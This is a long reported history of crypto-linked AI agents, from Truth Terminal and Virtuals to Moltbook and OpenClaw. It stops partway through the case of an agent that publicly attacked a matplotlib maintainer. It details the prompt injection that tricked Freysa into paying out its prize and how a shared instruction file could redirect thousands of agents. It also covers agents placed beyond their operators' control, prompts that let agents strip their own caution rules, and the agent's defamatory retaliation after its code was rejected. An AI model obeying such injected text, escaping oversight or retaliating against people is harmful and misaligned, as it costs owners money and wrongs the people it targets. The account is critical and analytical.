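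He may well believe all of this, but the theory has an obvious gap. Having many benevolent AIs around protects people from bad arguments much better than from a bad AI that can break into a computer or empty a bank account. The theory also suits his commercial interests, since his laboratory expects to have customers and his best advertisement is a lovable, misbehaving bot. The experiment was already running when he described it this way, and according to accounts of how it began, he mostly thought it was funny.

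Protos says more bluntly that Andreessen "invested in a human — not an automaton", and that both men played up the bot's independence because it made a good story. On this view, Truth Terminal was a very successful way of getting people to pay its owner. The criticism is fair about who had control but less fair about deception, since Ayrey had disclosed his filtering in July, three months before GOAT existed. He does fairly well if judged by whether his plan would survive full disclosure. However, most people who bought GOAT in October had seen the viral story about a robot millionaire, which spreads faster than a correction from the operator.

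*Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction on the forum LessWrong, treats the case as a warning shot, an early and fairly harmless sign of worse to come, and says it demonstrates that "AI can successfully manipulate markets". That seems too strong, because "manipulate" suggests a plan. There is no sign that the model had one, though the coin's creator and the traders who kept sending tokens to the bot did. The case does support the weaker claim that a language model with an audience can move a great deal of money without understanding money, provided that enough people expect to profit from what it posts.

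### Who owns the money?

In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation that lets the AI enter contracts with the help of human custodians. Dodge describes the foundation as a step towards a more concrete form of legal personhood. Ayrey hopes that Truth Terminal will become an investor and sit on his board once it has outgrown its "teenagehood". The bot has repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money.

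If MDZ is right, the arrangement had not settled the matter by 2026. MDZ puts the bot's earnings at $66 million and says the bot can't spend any of it, because the law doesn't provide for an AI owning property. The figure is doubtful, since MDZ doesn't say which tokens it counted or at what prices, and the claim about spending seems to conflict with its own story about the $1,000 for the image generator.

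The legal problem also exists only if the money belongs to the bot. Protos treats Ayrey as the owner, with the ordinary duties of someone who holds and promotes assets, including truth in advertising. If that is correct, he can sell the tokens whenever he likes, as far as the market allows, and he is responsible for what the account posts about them. If the money belongs to the foundation, its custodians have to sign for it, so a person has to approve the payment in either case.

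## Late 2024 and 2025: agents with tokens and keys of their own

In October 2024, developers who had seen how much money GOAT attracted began launching an agent and its token together. Many used Virtuals Protocol, a website where anyone could create both. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that developers had launched over 17,000 agents there by September 2025.

Luna, a virtual influencer from TikTok, was an early success. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the price of Luna's token rose dramatically once the agent could send tokens to people by itself, and speculators started looking for the next such agent. The other two members of Luna's TikTok trio soon had actively traded tokens as well. Another agent, aixbt, posted commentary on cryptocurrency markets, and holders of its token could use a market-analysis tool. The most valuable agent that Yu and colleagues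 examined was ai16z, which its promoters presented as a venture fund run by an AI. The name was a play on a16z, the usual abbreviation for Marc Andreessen's firm.

Haseeb Qureshi, a cryptocurrency investor, said these weren't agents but something more like chatbots with memecoins attached. They did little besides post on X, he said, according to The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025).

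### How a launch worked

Creating an agent on Virtuals cost 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency, or about $150 according to the documentation of a project called Pear by Virtuals. The creator could then buy some of the agent's tokens before anyone else. The platform sold the rest along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with every purchase.

In an example in Pear's documentation, the creator spends 2,000 VIRTUAL, about $3,000, and receives 24.8% of all the tokens. These numbers fit the constant-product formula that memecoin pools commonly use, if the pool starts with a notional 6,000 VIRTUAL and the platform takes a 1% fee. After the fee, the creator's 1,980 VIRTUAL brings the pool to 7,980, and 1,980 is 24.8% of 7,980. Later buyers pay more per token. When a pool reached about 42,000 VIRTUAL, according to Forkast, the token "graduated" to Uniswap, a public exchange run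 by software. By the same formula, the creator's $3,000 stake would then be worth over $100,000 on paper, whether or not the agent had posted anything.

A launch guide from Virtuals Protocol openly described a sequence in which the creator launches the agent, buys the planned share of tokens, tells friends and investors, and only then announces the launch on X. The public therefore arrives after the price has already risen.

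Creators could also earn money without selling their tokens. The platform charged 1% on every trade, and after graduation it earmarked this money for the agent's owner to cover running costs, according to Blockworks' *Virtuals*. The owner earned it whether the price rose or fell, as long as people kept trading.

The platform also did well, though probably not as well as it claimed. ChainCatcher (2025), summarizing a December 2024 interview with Virtuals' co-founder, gives the platform's revenue as more than $35 million. DefiLlama's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* records $20.6 million in fees up to the end of 2024. Fees were $19.5 million in the first quarter of 2025 but had fallen to $7 million by the third.

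### The peak and the losses

All agent tokens together were worth over $15 billion in early January 2025, according to The Block, and $12.55 billion by 13 January. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* used a different tracker and reported a fall from $20 billion on 6 January to $11.3 billion. The two trackers probably count different tokens as agent tokens. A few weeks later, BeInCrypto put the total at $8 billion. The tokens that Yu and colleagues studied eventually fell 93% on average from their peak prices. Among 13 projects in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), Virtuals' own currency, worth $409 million, accounts for about 90% of the remaining value, and most tokens of individual applications are worth less than $1 million each.

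These totals are market capitalisations, so people never invested or lost $15 billion in agents. Yu and colleagues measured gains and losses more directly by tracking 925,323 wallets that held the tokens of 11 projects, including Truth Terminal's. By the end of February 2026, 62% of the wallets had lost money, and the combined net loss was $191.7 million. The top 1% of winning wallets, 2,590 of them, made 81.4% of all profits, or $1.81 billion, and one wallet made $158.2 million from ai16z.

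Most people who lost money lost little. The median holder of ai16z was down $3.93, though a minority lost fortunes. The figures may understate what insiders made, because the method treats free tokens as if the recipient had bought them at the price on the day they arrived. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and the third works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Their bleak results are easier to believe because people in that business have little reason to make it look worse than it is.

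Token prices also had very little to do with how much money the agents managed. Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak, but in the same data the treasury the agent was supposed to invest never held more than $2,244.

### Building an agent with elizaOS

Virtuals handled the token, and people could build much of the agent with elizaOS, a free framework of ready-made parts that the programmer Shaw Walters and others launched in July 2024. ai16z was its flagship project. Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025) give a technical description of the framework in *Eliza*. They list cryptocurrency support as a feature Auto-GPT lacked, and they promise to open up such agents to people without much coding experience.

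A user starts by writing a character file, which serves the same purpose as the personality file in OpenClaw. It contains the agent's backstory, traits and writing style, and settings for the model and accounts the agent will use. The user then adds plugins that let the agent do things such as post on X or trade on a particular cryptocurrency network. Yu and colleagues counted over 90 plugins in the public registry.

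Suppose someone writes to the agent on X and recommends a coin. The program collects background information for the model, such as the wallet's balance, current prices and a boredom score computed from recent messages. The model then picks an action from a list, perhaps buying the coin. In Gao and colleagues' example code, the program first checks a trust score and cancels the purchase if the score is too low. Otherwise the purchase goes through, and another component saves useful facts from the conversation.

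The framework saved a lot of work, but it didn't make the model more capable. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that require browsing and tools, elizaOS agents averaged 19%, while GPT-4o averaged 29%. Gao and colleagues also claimed that projects using elizaOS had a combined value of over $20 billion. That is as much as the highest estimate for all agent tokens at the time, so it presumably includes projects whose value had little to do with their agents.

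Gao and colleagues stress that every part of elizaOS is an ordinary program "under the full control of its user". Developers would find that reassuring, but it weakened the case for any token marketed on the agent's independence.

### An agent that its makers couldn't override

Some developers wanted to give up that control and prove they had done so. On 29 October 2024, a group from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, which researches cryptocurrency networks, released an agent called Tee-Hee-He on X. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains the project and uses Truth Terminal as its example of the problem. Ayrey could log in to the bot's account, so followers couldn't know who had written a post. The developers called this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine that hid a human player. A promise to stay out of the account wouldn't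 solve it, because people can't choose to forget a password.

They also had a reason closer to showmanship. They wrote that watching a tightrope walker in a safety harness is unsatisfying, and that they wanted "the real deal". The same post has a half-serious declaration of independence for pet rocks and a passage about an AI's right to refuse requests. It is hard to judge how much of this they meant, but the engineering was careful.

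It relied on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. A program running inside can create a secret, such as a password, and use it without revealing it to anyone. This is simple for a cryptocurrency wallet, because the program can generate the key inside the sealed area and never send it out.

An X account is harder, because a person has to open it and X offers several ways to recover it. The developers gave the program the logins for an email account and an X account. It checked that the email account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated. It then did the same on X, linked the X account to that email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other logins. After that, any password reset email from X would go to an inbox that only the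 program could open.

Outsiders could check this by remote attestation. The processor produces a signed certificate containing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the software loaded into the sealed area. Anyone can download the published code, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. Another signature, traceable to the chip's manufacturer, Intel, shows that the certificate comes from genuine hardware. The program requested its certificate immediately after changing the password and included the name of the X account. A matching certificate is therefore good evidence that this code took over this account, provided the chip's protections hold and somebody competent has read the code. Nous Research left "TODO" in place of three of the links for this check, but it linked to the code and the hash at the end of the text.

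But the proof didn't cover the language model, which ran elsewhere. The program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and the developers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to return the model's real answers. Attestation also can't show that an agent decides anything interesting, since a program that posted a stored joke every 30 minutes could pass the same test without a language model.

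The release also had a time limit. The program was set to print the account's login details seven days after launch, in a log the developers could read, so that they could take the account back or pass it to another AI. They don't mention a similar arrangement for the wallet key. During the week they couldn't post as the agent or rewrite it, but they could switch off the one machine it ran on.

Of the five things an operator can hand over, Tee-Hee-He got more than Truth Terminal did. It had sole control of a wallet and, for a week, of a public account, and nobody could hold its posts for approval. It used this freedom to tweet every half hour. Its makers seem to have cared more about the limits than their showmanship suggests, since they chose a harmless activity and a short period for their first attempt.

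They had less control over the public. According to Phala, whose software the project used, someone created a memecoin named TEE about 90 minutes after the agent started. The agent's first post had given its wallet address. According to the headline of ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme*, the coin passed 40 million in value within six hours. Nous Research stated in bold capitals that the experiment had no connection with any token. By January 2025, elizaOS offered a plugin for trusted execution environments, so others could try the same thing with much less effort.

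### Talking Freysa out of the money

Even when an agent's operator can't access its keys, strangers can still send it messages. Freysa, another agent from late 2024, turned this into a game. It controlled prize money and was instructed never to pay it out. Players paid to send it messages, and anyone who got Freysa to release the money could keep it.

The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a limit of $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. The price doubled about every 90 messages, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports that 195 players made 482 attempts, the last of which cost $449.22. By then the prize had reached $47,316.05.

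The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, tricked Freysa instead of arguing that it should give the money away. According to The Decoder, the player claimed to have administrator access and told the bot to leave out its security warnings. The player then said that "approveTransfer", the command Freysa was supposed to use only if someone had convinced it to pay, was for accepting incoming money. Finally, the player offered to donate $100. The model called approveTransfer to accept the gift, and the program paid out the whole prize.

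This worked because a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's message as one text, with no reliable way to tell which parts have authority. Programmers call the technique prompt injection. The model could follow its rule against giving money away and still pay, because the message had changed what the payment command appeared to do.

The guard failed only once in 482 attempts, but that is too often when a single failure loses everything and strangers can keep trying. Ordinary code that blocked large payments whatever the model produced would have stopped p0pular.eth, but it would also have ended the game. Freysa's players knew what they were paying for, so the experiment was fair to them. If an operator connects a wallet to a similar agent outside such a game, strangers can try to take the money in it for free.

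### The aixbt theft

On 18 March 2025, a thief took ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from a wallet belonging to aixbt, the market commentator. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts the loss at 55.5 ether, about $106,200, and the break-in at 2:00 a.m. UTC. The attacker reportedly got into the dashboard the team used to control the agent and queued two prompts telling it to send the money, which it did. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), gives a similar account.

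It was at first unclear whether the bot had been manipulated, as Freysa had. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), which called the bot "supposedly autonomous", suggested that the attacker had coaxed it through social media posts. The account's operator, known as 0rxbt, said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and blamed the attacker's access to the dashboard. No detailed technical report had appeared by then, so most of the evidence comes from a team with a reason to protect the agent's reputation. Still, the team's explanation is plausible, and it isn't very flattering to them.

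If 0rxbt is right, making the model harder to persuade wouldn't have helped, because the thief sent the commands through the operator's own controls. An agent that holds money therefore has at least two weak points, the text it reads and the panel its operators use, and no bank can reverse a payment in ether. The team had limited the damage by keeping this money in what it called a simulation wallet, separate from its main systems.

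Tee-Hee-He's design would have prevented an attack through the dashboard, because nobody outside the sealed area could send it instructions as its operator. But developers who have locked themselves out can't make the kind of repairs aixbt's team made after the theft, when it paused the dashboard, moved to other servers and replaced the keys. If a sealed agent has a flaw in how it handles strangers' messages, the flaw stays until the timer runs out or someone stops the machine.

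The dashboard also casts doubt on aixbt's independence. A thief used it to queue a prompt that made the agent pay, and the team could presumably have done the same on any other day.

### How many were independent?

Nobody has a reliable count of how many agents from the boom were scripted or steered by people. The best attempt is by Yu and colleagues, who examined ten prominent projects that advertised AI for investment. Only three actively traded with pooled money. Two placed funds in standard interest-earning schemes, and the other five gave advice or ran simulations. The ten were chosen to cover different types, so the result doesn't mean 30% of all agents traded.

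Even for the agents that did trade, the researchers couldn't establish who had made the decisions, because the network's public record of a payment looks the same whether a program or a person signed it. Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses, so anyone could trace their payments, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any of the four was autonomous.

So the researchers asked the platforms' builders. The Virtuals team said that most agents were basic connections to other services, and that there were "not a ton" with advanced abilities to act. The elizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Both teams had commercial reasons to say the opposite, so these admissions are fairly strong evidence. They suggest that most agents from the boom were at best semi-autonomous, and that many were little more than chatbots, as Qureshi had said. Of the agents described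 here, only Tee-Hee-He came with evidence of independence that outsiders could check, and its makers sold no token.

In April 2026, the law firm Burwick Law filed a class action against Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others, claiming that they had marketed ai16z as a fund run by an independent agent while Walters and other insiders controlled it. According to Claim Depot, the complaint cites a Protos article of 30 October 2024, published within days of the launch, which reported that humans operated the agent. If that is accurate, the token went on to be worth more than $2.5 billion even though a correction had been available almost from the start.

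The court never decided whether the claim was true. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), Walters called it "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight, and in August 2026 he settled by handing over its remaining money. By then all the tokens together were worth about $305,000, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*. Walters complained about the gambling culture around the token and promised that Eliza would never have another one. He plans to keep building agents.

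## November 2025 to February 2026: OpenClaw and Moltbook

Most people who launched agents during the token boom wanted something to sell, but Peter Steinberger's free program OpenClaw spread because people found it useful. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a digital personal assistant that works with the messaging service of its owner's choice. By 30 January 2026 it had over 114,000 GitHub stars, which programmers give to projects they like. Some people bought a small desktop computer just to run OpenClaw, reasoning that it then couldn't destroy their main one, but still connected the program to their private email.

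The program changed names three times in January 2026. In OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a page of the project's documentation, it was named Clawdis on 2 January and Clawdbot two days later. It then became Moltbot, a name Bau Lab traces to how lobsters shed their shells to grow, and was OpenClaw by the end of the month.

### What Steinberger built

Steinberger built an assistant for a single owner, and nothing in its design required it to interact with strangers. The project's documents give a fairly clear idea of the intended owner, someone who wants a program that starts work without being asked, doesn't want constant notifications, and finds ordinary chatbots bland and timid.

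The central part is the gateway, a program that runs continuously in the background on the owner's computer. It receives messages from WhatsApp, Telegram and similar services, sends them to the model, and runs the tools the model requests. According to OpenClaw's introduction to the software, these tools run directly on the owner's machine unless the owner sets up a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. By default, strangers need the owner's approval to message the agent, but the agent can still come across a stranger's text in an email or on a web page.

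Owners extend the agent with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with a script attached. Willison found people sharing thousands of them and warned that a skill can steal its user's cryptocurrency. The agent can also improvise. One agent negotiated with several car dealers by email and bought its owner a car. Another converted a voice message into a different audio format, found an access key for OpenAI's services, and used it to get a transcript.

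The agent's memory is a set of files, including its personality file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Its instructions include having opinions and looking for an answer before asking the owner. OpenClaw Launchpad's *OpenClaw SOUL.md Guide* quotes another line from the official template, "This file is yours to evolve", which comes with a request that the agent tell its user about any changes.

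OpenClaw's documentation also offers a prompt that an owner can paste in to make the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md, adding strong opinions and deleting "every rule that sounds corporate". By May 2026 the SOUL.md template included a rule that the agent should check before taking public actions nobody had asked for. An agent could therefore have permission to rewrite the file that contained its instructions to be careful. SOUL.md became important in the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer in February 2026.

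### Joining Moltbook

Moltbook, a separate project, opened in the last days of January 2026. It was a discussion site modelled on Reddit, with communities called submolts. Officially, only AI agents could post, though humans were welcome to observe.

To join Moltbook, an owner sent their agent one message with a link to a file on Moltbook's server. The agent followed the instructions in the file, which included commands for downloading Moltbook's skill to the owner's computer and registering an account. The agent then sent its owner a link, and the owner posted a tweet to prove that the agent was theirs. A later copy of the instructions on ClawHub, the site where OpenClaw users share skills, also required the owner to confirm an email address.

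The skill included a paragraph for the agent to add to HEARTBEAT.md, the list it reads whenever its timer wakes it. If four or more hours had passed since its last visit to Moltbook, the agent was to fetch another file from Moltbook's server "and follow it".

### One heartbeat, from waking to posting

If an owner installs the skill and goes to work with the computer left on, the gateway keeps sending the model a standard prompt. It does this every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the owner connects through an Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's documentation. In early January 2026, the default prompt was an instruction to read HEARTBEAT.md, consider outstanding tasks and "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day.

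At 9:00 the agent's notes show that it last visited Moltbook at 7:00, and nothing else needs attention. The model outputs a fixed phrase meaning that all is well. The gateway recognises the phrase and discards the reply, so the owner gets no message.

At 11:00 four hours have passed, so the agent fetches the file from Moltbook's server. Glama's *Moltbook*, a developer's notes on the site, lists the steps in an early version of the file. The agent was to check for private messages, read the feed, and consider posting if its last post was more than 24 hours old. It could then explore, comment and upvote. The model requests the feed, then writes a post. One suggestion in Moltbook's skill was to share something the agent had helped its human with that day, so the post might be about sorting the owner's holiday photos. The program sends the post to Moltbook with the agent's access key and records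 the time of the visit.

The agent was supposed to notify its owner only when necessary, such as about a request for a private conversation or a controversial mention. An owner could easily go a week without knowing what the agent had posted.

Accounts of Moltbook differ on whether agents visited every four hours or every 30 minutes, partly because they confuse OpenClaw's timer with Moltbook's separate instruction, and partly because Moltbook changed that instruction. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that Moltbook shortened the interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that followed the instruction would then visit 48 times a day instead of six.

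### One file and many agents

Moltbook could make that change without asking the owners. The early routine in Glama's notes had agents check daily for a new version of the skill, so they could pick up new instructions by themselves.

Anyone who controlled Moltbook's server could change the agents' instructions by editing a few sentences. Software companies also change what runs on their customers' computers when they send out updates, but the effect of new instructions would depend on what else the agents could do. Some had access to email accounts, private files or a phone. Most models would probably refuse a plain request to send in any passwords they could find, but a better disguised request might work, as Freysa's winner had shown with a fake donation. Willison wrote that users had better hope the site's owner never turned on them and that nobody broke into the site. An automatic scan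 in ClawHub's *Moltbook* marked one version of the skill as suspicious for the same reason.

Moltbook was vulnerable to a break-in almost immediately. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, including the access keys of about 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media reported that outsiders could use the database to post as any agent. Moltbook went offline and reset the keys. An attacker who controlled the instruction file would have been worse, because they could have reached the owners' computers as well as the accounts.

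Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to measure the files' influence by comparing activity before and after each change. In the best example, a redesign around 1 March added the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while," and posts fell from 33,868 a day to 17,616. The researchers had only four days of data after the change and no unaffected agents for comparison, so the file may not explain the whole drop.

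They also found that after Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main community on 14 February, such posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. This result is weaker than it looks, because their share of the community's posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. The community's total number of posts must therefore have fallen by about 80% too, and the ban can't explain much of that decline.

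The researchers also argue that agents followed checklist steps and ignored general advice. When "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy" became an explicit step, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. So the agents followed even checklist steps inconsistently. But an attacker who reaches many thousands of agents can succeed even if only a few follow a malicious instruction.

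### How many agents, and how many people?

The most famous claim is that 1.5 million agents joined Moltbook within 72 hours. Published counts measure different things, and most are far lower.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 32,912 | Agents shown on the homepage on 30 January | Willison |
| Over 150,000 | Agents registered within 72 hours of opening | Li |
| 1.5 million | Agents the site claimed at the time of the breach | Wiz, cited by Li |
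| About 17,000 | Human accounts behind those 1.5 million | Wiz, cited by Li |
| 55,932 | Agents that appeared as authors by 10 February | Li |
| 120,811 | Agents that had posted by 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| 106,916 | X accounts linked to agents by 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |

Moltbook's database had entries for 1.5 million agents under 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit registrations, so anybody could write a short loop that created thousands of agents, most of which would never post.

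The count of X accounts appears to contradict this. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every X account controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms and that 106,916 separate people each ran their own agent. Their data cover five more weeks and only agents with a linked owner, which explains some of the difference from Wiz's figure. But one person can open many X accounts, and these don't look much like the accounts of 106,916 people. The median account had no followers, and 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a description.

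Li also found what looked like a bot farm. Four agents wrote 32% of the comments collected up to then, nearly all of them on 5 February, and when they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Probably tens of thousands of people were behind Moltbook, but nobody has a reliable count.

### The excitement, and a test of it

The sensation came from the agents' posts, in which they appeared to debate their own consciousness, invent a secret language and declare humanity obsolete. They also had a religion, Crustafarianism, whose founding post said that 63 seats for prophets were still available. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI development escapes human control. Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's director of AI, called it one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" things he had seen. A related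 memecoin rose 1,800%.

Willison also loved the site, but he called much of it "the expected science fiction slop". He was more impressed by the practical tips. One agent explained how its owner had given it remote control of his Android phone, which it tested by scrolling through TikTok.

Li, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to find out whether people were behind the dramatic posts by measuring how regularly agents posted. An agent woken by its heartbeat timer should post at fairly even intervals, but a person prompting it at will makes the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

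By this measure, 54.8% of agents were human-influenced, 15.3% were autonomous, and 29.9% were unclear. These are shares of agents, not of activity, and the autonomous agents posted about twice as often as the human-influenced ones. The figures cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, or 18% of the agents in Li's data.

An unattended agent can also easily fail the test. If an agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours, perhaps because somebody closed the laptop for a day, the average gap is 10 hours and the standard deviation is about 10.4. The score is 1.04, so the agent counts as human-influenced even though nobody prompted it.

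Moltbook's own change of 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks, could have had the same effect. An agent that posted on every visit, with 20 gaps of four hours and then 100 gaps of half an hour, would score about 1.2 while doing exactly what the file required. Zerhoudi and colleagues provide further evidence against the method. They measured the timing of posts and comments by the 100 most active agents still running in March and found that 99 were irregular, though most of these were obviously automated. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

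Li's main check on the method was the shutdown after the breach. In the first six hours after Moltbook restarted, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that the reset had cut off every agent and that those with attentive owners got new keys first. Elsewhere, Li reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and argues that heartbeat agents came back before people did because they didn't need reconnecting. These explanations conflict, because the first assumes that every agent had to be reconnected and the second assumes that heartbeat agents did not. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours but gives start and end times almost 68 hours apart.

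Li traced six popular themes, including the religion and the secret language, to their first posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six first posters had a usable timing score, and four agents picked at random from all those Li scored would have about an even chance of including none from the autonomous group (0.847^4 ≈ 0.51).

Li's conclusion that people were behind much of the drama may well be right anyway, because there is better evidence for it than the timing of posts. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent without using a model. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, found that several of the most viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

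Another study, summarised in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026), found that activity peaked during American and European business hours. Its researchers took this as a sign that people were triggering the posts, but it could also mean that owners shut their computers at night.

Even perfect timing data would not show how an owner had shaped an agent beforehand. An owner may write a SOUL.md that makes an agent a prophet of the lobster religion, and the agent may then post every four hours without help. Another agent may post only when its owner says "go and have a look at Moltbook", and then write something the owner did not expect. Li's method would classify the first agent as autonomous and the second as human-influenced, although the first owner had more influence over the content.

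### What the agents did there

The agents hardly talked to one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In 85.6% of the discussions, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of posts had no comments from the agent that wrote them. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. A classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered. Neither the travel community nor the chess community contained anything about its subject.

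The conversations were missing because, until the March redesign, the checklist had no step for looking at replies to an agent's own posts. Their absence under those instructions doesn't show that language models can't hold a conversation with each other.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for agents giving one another risky instructions. They examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents and reported that 18.4% of the posts contained "action-inducing" language. They also found that other agents were more likely to answer such posts with warnings, which they interpret as an early form of self-regulation.

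For the 18.4% figure, Manik and Wang counted any post with at least one word or phrase from a list that included "do", "use" and "should". A harmless post such as "you should see this picture" would qualify, so the figure doesn't measure danger. They identified warnings in the same way, by looking for words like "risky". Longer posts are more likely to contain a listed word, and they may attract different comments for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether any agent carried out an instruction. They also assume that no human wrote any of the posts, so the study doesn't help establish how autonomous the agents were.

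The clearest harm researchers found was to the agents' owners. Brach and colleagues collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days and found that agents had published access keys, passwords and the secret phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets on a site open to everyone. Such leaks were rare. The researchers' filter for all kinds of personal information changed only 0.47% of the text fields, but a single secret phrase is enough to empty a wallet.

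They also tested whether Moltbook would harm future models trained on it. After they trained an existing model on the posts, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to as low as 18.7%. Training the same model on an equal amount of human writing from Reddit caused a similar drop, to about 21%. They concluded that Moltbook was closer to a "harmless slopocalypse" than to a catastrophe, though they still see some risk in what the agents could do.

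Musk's comment looks wrong, since agents that rarely answer each other and stop posting after a change to a checklist are not escaping anyone's control. Karpathy's remark is easier to defend because he was describing how it felt to watch, and nobody had seen so many agents in one place before.

The owners' behaviour is more remarkable than the agents'. At least thousands of people let a stranger's server regularly influence what a program on their own computer did. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that Moltbook offered them no payment or token. Willison thought the demand for such assistants was real and that people would keep taking bigger risks as long as nothing terrible happened. He hadn't been brave enough to install OpenClaw himself, and he picked it as the software most likely to cause a disaster like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after engineers had got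 used to a known fault.

### After the boom

Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, and Meta has bought Moltbook. Hiring Steinberger doesn't give OpenAI control over the copies of OpenClaw people already run, because the program is open source and works with many companies' models. Meta's purchase matters more to existing users, because whoever owns Moltbook's server can edit the file that the agents fetch and follow.

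Fewer agents were fetching it by then. The number of agents active each day peaked at 33,790 on 11 February, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped by early March. Moltbook later counted about 200,000 agents that a human had verified, but verification is permanent, so that total includes agents whose owners have since switched them off.

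## February 2026: the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer

Most of Moltbook's agents wrote for one another, but some OpenClaw agents interacted with people. One of them, MJ Rathbun, had the job of finding and fixing bugs in free scientific software. On 11 February 2026 it published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's name apparently comes from a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans, in keeping with OpenClaw's lobster theme.

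### The rejected code

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request on GitHub, which a maintainer reviews and then either merges or closes. Agents make it very easy to propose changes, but somebody still has to read them. In his first blog post on the episode, which Longterm Wiki has preserved, Shambaugh wrote that low-quality AI contributions were straining the maintainers. Matplotlib therefore required any new code to involve a person who could show that they understood the change.

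The agent's change was small. To make a two-column table from a list of horizontal positions and a list of vertical ones, a program can use a standard function that alternates between the lists as it writes them to memory, which is slow. It's faster to copy each list whole and then treat the rows as columns, which moves no more data. In *Two Hours of War*, a post on the agent's blog, Rathbun (2026) reported three places in matplotlib where the faster method could safely replace the slower one. The operation then took 13.18 millionths of a second instead of 20.63, or 36% less time.

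Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, and he says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he spent more time describing and measuring it than he would have needed to make the change. Matplotlib keeps some easy tasks, including this one, for people who are new to the project, so that they can learn on something real with a maintainer's help. Shambaugh closed the agent's request with a note that the task was for human contributors. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the code from anyone.

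### The attack and the apology

The agent then searched GitHub for Shambaugh's earlier work. It found at least seven of his performance improvements that the project had accepted, including one that made some code 25% faster, and accused him of hypocrisy. In a line quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, the agent wrote, "But because I'm an AI, my 36% isn't welcome." Comparing the percentages was irrelevant because Shambaugh hadn't refused the code for being too slow.

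The post was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to Shambaugh, it called his decision discrimination, speculated that he was insecure and protecting a fiefdom, and presented invented details as fact. It also used personal information found elsewhere online to argue that he was "better than this". The agent then left a link under the closed request, with a comment that Willison reproduces: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

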